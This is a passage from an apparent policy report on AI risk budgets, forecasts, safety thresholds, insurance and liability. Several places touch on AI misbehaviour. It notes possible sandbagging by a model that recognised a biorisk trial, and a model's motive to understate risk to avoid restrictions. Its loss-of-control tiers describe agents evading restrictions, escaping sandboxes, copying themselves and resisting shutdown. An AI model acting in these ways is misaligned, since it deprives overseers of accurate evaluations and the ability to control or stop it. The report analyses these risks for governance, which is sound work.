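| Major harm event in a 2026 expert survey | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The last rate is 20,000 times the first. None of these definitions was meant to put a price on a life, but a company that used one in its risk budget would be doing so. A $20 million budget would allow 200 expected deaths a year at $100,000 per death, but only one at $20 million per death.

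A regulator can avoid part of the difficulty by setting separate limits for deaths, financial losses and leaked personal records. A developer would have to meet all of them and could not make up for excess deaths by reducing other harms. Separate limits make trade-offs visible, but someone still has to weigh one harm against another when a safety measure affects both. For example, a company that stores customers' conversations for longer to detect cyberattacks reduces financial losses but increases the damage a leak could do.

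They also leave out harms that nobody knows how to count. A regulator could count AI-generated false news stories, but the number is a poor guide to how much less people trust accurate ones. For these harms, a rule about conduct, such as a ban on certain uses, is probably better than an invented number.

### Biological weapons and thin data

Anterola and colleagues could not justify a numerical estimate of the risk from biological attacks, even though deaths from an attack are easy to count. They started from the same calculation as for cyberattacks, which uses the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Analysts can compare these quantities with records for cybercrime, but not for biological attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the recent rate is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll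 is hypothetical. They left the number of attempts and the death toll blank and concentrated on the chance of success.

They divided an attempt into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly cover the stages where the attacker's main problem is a lack of knowledge. The best AI models have nearly reached the top score on questions about planning, and score about 52% on a test of practical virology where human experts average about 22%. Other stages depend on physical materials and hands-on skill, and no test covers the delivery of a weapon.

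That gap matters because the chances at each stage multiply. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success at each of two early stages, which quadruples the chance of completing the whole attempt. The risk could be serious if the remaining stages together succeed 1 time in 100, but it would be a hundred times smaller if they succeed 1 time in 10,000, and the tests can't distinguish the two cases.

Trials that cover more of the process have given unclear results. In Anthropic's trials with experts, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2 times in advance. Testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small, that Anthropic published no margins of error, and that a model that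 recognised the trial might have given less help than it could, so the apparent rise and later fall may not be real.

Experts can still supply numbers, as they did for the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But these figures are judgements, and no record of past attacks can show whether they are ten times too high or too low. They are a reasonable basis for spending money on screening DNA orders, but a poor one for telling a company that it has used exactly 40% of its biological risk allowance.

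Anterola and colleagues think their result shows what is missing. To set a limit, regulators would need estimates of how much AI helps at the physical stages. Several teams of specialists could produce these using the same procedure. New laboratory tools are also making those stages easier, so the estimates would need frequent revision.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed and lists other estimates, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25% a year earlier.

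Surveys have produced much lower figures for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned a panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and, alongside forecasts by AI models, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The second post introduced AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading AI models answer similar questions.

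| Who, and when | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 | 0.47% / 6% |
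| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from one kind of risk | Late 2030 | Over 5% for each of 24 risks, even with mitigations |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions. The same panel gave a 2% chance of one event by 2050 and a 62% chance of another, because the second requires only 50 deaths. Saeri and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the panel's threshold of 10% of humanity, and their financial threshold of $100 billion is even easier to reach in practice. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, as Anterola and colleagues assumed, a one-fifth increase for a single year would be enough.

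The 24 figures from that survey don't give a total either. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. But one event could fall into several of the categories. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of conclusion because they didn't ask for the combined probability, which a risk budget would need.

The definition behind an estimate can quickly get lost, as happened with Amodei's. When Axios asked for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute later described his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's wording could include extinction, but it could also include a permanent dictatorship.

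Different definitions can't explain the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the panel's. Interpolating between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives roughly a 0.8% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2036. Hubinger gave more than ten times that probability to a more severe outcome, the death of everyone. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator would arrive at a very different risk budget depending on which estimate it used.

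Part of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve. The panel's median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. Forecasters have a record of expecting too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists in the institute's 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave 9%, 7% and 20%. If the panel is also expecting too little progress, its rapid-progress figures deserve more weight, though even those are far below Hubinger's.

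The tournament doesn't show whose long-range estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Skill at predicting test scores may also have little to do with skill at predicting extinction.

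People's estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey the institute reported in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the survey asked for odds and gave examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

Automated forecasts remove some of these problems. AI models can answer hundreds of consistently worded questions, covering many levels of severity, and answer them again whenever the news changes. AIRO's estimate of a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months is also in the form a yearly budget needs. If such a catastrophe killed 800 million people, that would be 80,000 expected deaths a year from the whole industry. The dashboard can also show what changes the estimate. When the models assumed faster progress over the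 following six months than they expected, their figure for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test, so AIRO's answers deserve about as much attention as a good human panel's. But they aren't independent measurements, because the four models learned from much of the same text, including published arguments about AI risk. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because AI systems would be estimating the danger of AI systems. A model with the goal of avoiding restrictions would have a reason to give a low number.

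### The record of reactors and the space shuttle

Supporters of risk budgets often cite nuclear power and aerospace as precedents. The history of both is less tidy than that suggests.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine. It used fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of broken parts and human errors, and event trees, which follow an initial failure through the safety systems that might stop it. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger of a deadly accident at any of 100 reactors with that of a meteor strike.

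In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but not the totals. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and believed the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It also criticized how the study had treated fires, earthquakes and failures with a shared cause. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown the danger in 1975. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set light to some cables, and the fire disabled many of a reactor's safety systems at once. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable.

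Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study they had just disowned had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Although its estimate of the total risk was unreliable, its ranking of dangers would have been a better guide than the regulators' own.

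Later experience suggests that the total was too low. By 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had melted five cores. That is about one melted core per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough because the study covered two American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was very different from either. An error of that size would invalidate a claim to have met a strict limit, but it is small compared with the disagreements about AI risk.

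American regulators responded by changing how they used the numbers. In 1988 the commission asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Its 1995 policy called for wider use of risk calculations to complement the older engineering rules. An operator still needs several layers of protection even if a calculation suggests that one would be enough.

The space shuttle's record shows that the accuracy of a risk estimate can depend on who makes it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Over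 the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimates and nearly 1,500 times management's.

The shuttle engineers had inspected cracked turbine blades and damaged seals, and a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Nobody studying human extinction has evidence like that, so the shuttle episode isn't a reason to treat researchers such as Hubinger as the working engineers of AI and trust their figures over everyone else's. It supports the narrower conclusion that an organisation with a launch schedule to keep shouldn't have the final word on its own risk.

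### What an uncertain estimate can support

In response to Hubinger's remark, Gold (2026) argued against putting numbers on AI existential risk in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. People assume a percentage from a senior researcher rests on evidence, Gold argued, but Hubinger's had no data, model or track record behind it, and a researcher can warn people of a danger without inventing a probability. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while outsiders hear it as they would an aircraft maker's prediction that one in ten of its next planes would crash.

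The complaint is fair when someone gives only a percentage. It is weaker against a published risk model, because a critic can accept one step and dispute another, as the cyber experts did. Collman and colleagues want AI companies to publish their numbers partly so that others can say they are wrong. They have a stake in the result, since they expect honest totals to show that the companies' work is unacceptably dangerous. But a company that believed the opposite would have just as good a reason to publish.

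*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the use of rough numbers on the grounds that when a decision can't wait and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with whatever probabilities they have. The engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on.

How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. Ranking safety measures is among the least demanding uses, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier example, classifiers removed 60% of the harm from cyber misuse and identity checks removed 50%. If the true harm were a tenth of the estimate, or ten times as much, the classifiers would still remove more. Jackson and colleagues argue that when two risk models give different estimates of total damage but rank the same measures in the same order, the shared ranking is useful evidence.

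Rankings are less reliable when the measures address different hazards. Faster response to abuse removed a fifth of the $240 million in cyber harm, or $48 million, while limits on agents removed $30 million of accident harm. If the true cyber harm were only $24 million, faster response would remove $4.8 million, and limits on agents would rank higher. Comparing cyber safeguards with protection against loss of control is even harder, since the estimate for loss of control could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

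Analysts can also use an uncertain model to find where they need better evidence, by varying one input at a time within its plausible range and seeing how much the total changes. If doubling the average ransom barely affects the estimated harm but doubling the number of gangs doubles it, they know to check the number of gangs first. Even without a total, the biological model showed that researchers had concentrated their tests on the wrong stages.

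Setting and enforcing a risk limit requires better estimates than choosing between safety measures does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds may be good enough for that choice, but that enforcement may need conservative assumptions and upper bounds. Most AI risk models can't produce a credible upper bound, because it would have to account for scenarios nobody listed and the chance that the model is wrong.

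An incomplete risk estimate is better at showing that a system is over its limit than at showing that it is under. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and analysts find a 2% chance from three well-supported scenarios alone. A regulator could reasonably stop the release, because further scenarios could only add to the total, and the 2% would have to be at least twenty times too high for the system to comply. If the same three scenarios came to 0.01%, the system could still be over the limit because of scenarios the analysts hadn't counted.

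Better arithmetic alone can't show that a developer meets the smallest limits. To certify that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, a developer would need to know that unlisted hazards and mistakes in its own reasoning together contribute less than that. If a flaw in the risk model could hide a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the chance of such a flaw would also have to be below one in a thousand. No one who builds risk models for advanced AI has a track record that could justify such confidence.

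## Alternatives where a budget cannot be relied on

A regulator that doesn't trust a risk estimate enough to enforce a limit can keep the budget and add a margin for error, or switch to a rule that needs less information, but both options have drawbacks.

### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin between the estimated risk and the limit. Caputo and colleagues would make it larger where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is severe. A company that wanted a smaller buffer would need evidence to justify it, and more evidence for a more dangerous system.

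One way to apply this is to multiply each estimate by a safety factor before counting it against the budget. Suppose a developer estimates $8 million of expected harm a year from petty fraud, which is well documented, and another $8 million from attacks on power grids, which are rare and far more destructive. If the regulator sets a factor of 2 for fraud and 10 for grid attacks, the two hazards count as $16 million and $80 million, nearly filling a $100 million budget even though the unadjusted estimates total only $16 million. If better data justified lowering the grid factor from 10 to 4, the developer would free up $48 million, so safety factors give companies a reason to measure risk better.

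Adding up buffered figures would be too strict if the errors were independent, because ten estimates are unlikely to all be far too low. But estimates of AI risk often rely on the same tests and the same few experts, so many could be too low together.

To set a buffer, a regulator has to know roughly how wrong the estimate could be. Experts have at least given ranges for ransomware, but for loss of control, a tenfold buffer might be far too small, while a thousandfold buffer might rule out every advanced model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, still recommends margins of safety. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution, so that limits are in place before severe harm occurs.

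### Tiers based on scenarios or capabilities

Where the nature of a risk makes numbers impossible, Caputo and colleagues would sort systems into tiers by scenario. Risk managers would choose a few representative scenarios of harm, put the full scenario in the top tier, and put partial versions of it in the lower tiers. For loss of control, the tiers might be:

1. An agent works around a restriction during a test.
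2. An agent gets out of its test environment and reaches outside systems.
3. An agent copies itself to computers that its developer doesn't control.
4. An agent keeps running despite a coordinated attempt to shut it down.

The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other systems would already be in the second tier. The regulator could attach a response to each tier without knowing how likely the next one is. But it would need a plausible account of how the harm develops, and the scheme would give little warning if a system went straight from the first tier to the fourth. The regulator also couldn't add tiers together, so it couldn't tell whether three systems in the second tier were more dangerous than one in the third.

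Caputo and colleagues would use capability tiers only where scenarios don't work either. Tiers just require tests of what a model can do, which is why companies already use them. But a test shows only the least a model can do, and a model with uneven abilities may do poorly on the tested tasks and still be strong at a dangerous one that nobody tested.

### Capability thresholds informed by risk estimates

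Companies could choose their capability thresholds more carefully than they have. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that most of these thresholds had come from AI companies, "with little explanation of how they were arrived at". Koessler and colleagues propose deriving the thresholds from a limit on risk. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. After that, staff would mostly compare test results with the capability threshold instead of estimating the risk of each new model. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to decide which safety measures are adequate.

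An error in the risk model would then shift the threshold. Suppose the risk grows tenfold with every 20 percentage points on a hacking test. If analysts underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, they would set the threshold 20 points too high. Between May 2024 and October 2025, the highest known scores on Cybench rose by roughly 2.5 points a month. At that rate, the safeguards would arrive about eight months late. That delay could be disastrous for some hazards, but it is easier to plan for than a tenfold error in a yearly risk total.

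While risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform the capability threshold but not fully determine it. They would give risk limits a more direct role if the estimates improved. One advantage they see in having a risk limit is that the company can replace a safeguard when a better one appears.

They consider an even cruder measure, the computing power used to train a model, useful only as an initial filter. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

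### Two thresholds that need no estimate of harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed two thresholds that don't depend on an estimate of harm. Both are minimum standards for every company.

The cyber floor uses the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview completed. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model finished the attack even once in a fixed number of trials. Each trial would allow up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The limit matters because models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, with no sign of levelling off.

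No model had finished the attack before April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished in ten tries. In April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 tries out of 10 and Mythos Preview in 6.

Two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. That range is too wide for a precise risk estimate, but it excludes zero. Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no trigger partly because a company could endlessly dispute a specific cutoff such as 5%. Their rule requires the lower end of the range to be above zero, but a single success always meets that requirement.

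The test can easily miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials. With 50 trials, it would still have an 8% chance of failing them all.

A shared floor would have treated the two April models alike. OpenAI's own threshold led it to add safeguards to GPT-5.5. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, which did better on this test, but restricted access to it anyway. But a shared floor doesn't show how strong the safeguards need to be, and it stops distinguishing between models once all the leading ones can finish the attack. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher levels for models that find software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended networks.

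The other floor is for AI that speeds up AI research. A company would cross it if a model made AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues measure progress as

rate = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an older and a newer model from the same company on an index that combines many benchmarks, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16, so progress was roughly 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five.

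The factor of five makes two companies' policies consistent. OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold speed-up for "several months", and Anthropic's was a doubling over a year. Three months at five times the usual rate bring 15 months of progress, and a year at double the rate brings two years, so both give a year more progress than normal.

However, the floor misses slower accelerations that have the same effect. At 2.7 times the trend, a company would gain the same extra year of progress in about seven months without crossing the floor. A company that stayed at four times the trend permanently would never cross it. The measure also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. A company could also delay a release to keep its measured rate down.

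More computing power could also cause a jump in the rate, even without help from AI researchers. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress might justify extra precautions whatever the cause, because it also raises the other risks from AI. They couldn't set a similar floor for biological weapons because of the gaps in testing described earlier.

### Safeguards required at any cost

A regulator can also require particular safeguards without letting companies weigh the cost against the benefit. Caputo and colleagues suggest this for protecting model weights from theft, starting as soon as a company begins developing the model. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's filters, identity checks or monitoring. The protection is therefore worth having across a wide range of estimates of the danger, and the regulator needs to know only which security practices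 work.

The case for such a rule is strongest where regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. In the earlier example, a developer could avoid paying for more safeguards by slightly lowering its risk estimate, which would not exempt it from a security requirement that applied regardless of the estimate.

Fixed rules can become outdated quickly. If a law in early 2025 had required the misuse classifiers Anthropic was using then, companies would have had no reason to develop the far cheaper version Anthropic had within about a year, and the law might have barred them from using it. Caputo and colleagues suggest updating the rules as the technology improves, but regulators would have to do this often.

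A regulator could instead require a result, such as security that can withstand a skilled criminal group, and let companies choose the method. This would restore the incentive to find cheaper safeguards, but someone would have to test whether each company had achieved the result.

### Prices instead of limits

Another approach is to charge companies for the risk they create. If the fee equalled the expected harm, a company would have a reason to keep reducing risk even when already under a cap. For example, it would gain by spending $2 million to remove $20.4 million of expected harm. However, the regulator would lose control of the total risk, because a rich enough company could pay the fee and take the risk.

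*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run and that the government cover the losses if a disaster follows. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey.

Developers would want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would counter this with the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a scoring method that pays people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to choose "above 1%" but 30% chose it, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

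The scoring method rewards experts for honest estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong when nobody knows the true probability. If the experts estimate a 0.1% chance that a training run leads to a $500 billion disaster, the fee would be $500 million. If the true probability could be ten times lower or higher, the right fee could be anywhere from $50 million to $5 billion. Setting a fee therefore requires the same probability estimate as a risk budget. If the estimate is too low, a budget lets through a model that should have failed, while a fee encourages the developer to spend too little on safety.

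Such prices can be crude. According to Trout, the American government charged nuclear operators for indemnity by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

Other parts of the nuclear system worked better. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends three of its features for AI disasters. The developer alone would be liable, victims wouldn't have to prove that it was careless, and the law would cap the amount it owed. Developers would also have to buy insurance. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay on its own, but doubts that raising it much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

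Trout expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with operators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, once got a utility's chief executive removed by sending warnings that had been ignored to the company's board and the regulator. AI insurers would have a harder job at first, because reactors were easier to inspect than neural networks are, and engineers largely agreed on what a safe reactor looked like.

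### What insurers cover now

Many insurers have so far been withdrawing from AI risk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. The regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes one standard exclusion that removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI.

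Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

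Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses, exclude others, and leave coverage of others unclear, and that a fourth group falls outside ordinary private insurance. The worst disasters may belong in that last group. Anthropic warned in its stock market listing filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance hadn't fully paid for even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

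The AI insurance market could recover. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. It treats catastrophes separately. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market, which could speed up AI adoption.

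### Pricing disasters in advance

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and makes them estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for severe AI risks.

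The terrorism exercise has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues think insurers and officials would learn to analyse unfamiliar disasters by repeating the exercise, and that the insurers' discipline would help calm exaggerated fears.

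They acknowledge that an AI disaster might spread around the world and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city. They answer that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that a trial would cost little. The extension of the programme they want to copy is not yet final. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both houses of Congress had passed seven-year extensions but still had to settle their differences.

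The exercise would supply only half of the estimate a risk budget needs, because insurers would say how much a given disaster would cost but not how likely it is. The questions would also have to cover all the damage, not just what insurers would pay, because an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies might owe nothing.

### Losses nobody could pay

Liability works poorly when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. A developer worth $100 billion might have a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm would be $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss would be only $100 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

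Insurance and government cover can close part of that gap, but not for the largest disasters. Trout notes that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. A fee collected in advance would still discourage taking the risk, but its size would depend entirely on an estimated probability that no one can check, and the money couldn't compensate anyone if nobody survived.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages for accidents that could have become much larger disasters. If an accident caused $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* also recommends expanding punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. Trout objects that courts would be guessing the probability of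 disaster, that some disasters may not be preceded by smaller accidents, and that companies might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety.

### Red lines

Some people believe that certain outcomes, such as human extinction, are unacceptable whatever the benefit. A red line forbids such an outcome, so nobody has to put a value on the lives lost or compare them with a company's profits. It also rules out any benefits, including medical advances, that might have justified a small risk.

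Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a rule against every such chance would forbid nearly all AI development and much else. Limiting the rule to "significant" chances would require a definition of significant. Raman and colleagues, who offer guidance on setting thresholds for intolerable outcomes but don't set any themselves, recommend considering the likelihood of each outcome together with its severity. Doing so requires the estimates that a ban seemed to make unnecessary.

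A risk cutoff for each decision wouldn't be enough either. If the cutoff were one in a million, 1,000 decisions just under it would create a total risk of about one in a thousand, and limiting that total would again require a risk budget.

A regulator can avoid much of this by banning actions instead of outcomes. It could forbid companies to publish the weights of any model that completes the simulated network attack, or to let a model train its successor without human approval. Inspectors could check compliance with either rule without estimating a probability. Such bans would stop some harmless projects and miss dangers that nobody had thought to list. The regulator would also still have to judge which actions were dangerous enough to forbid.
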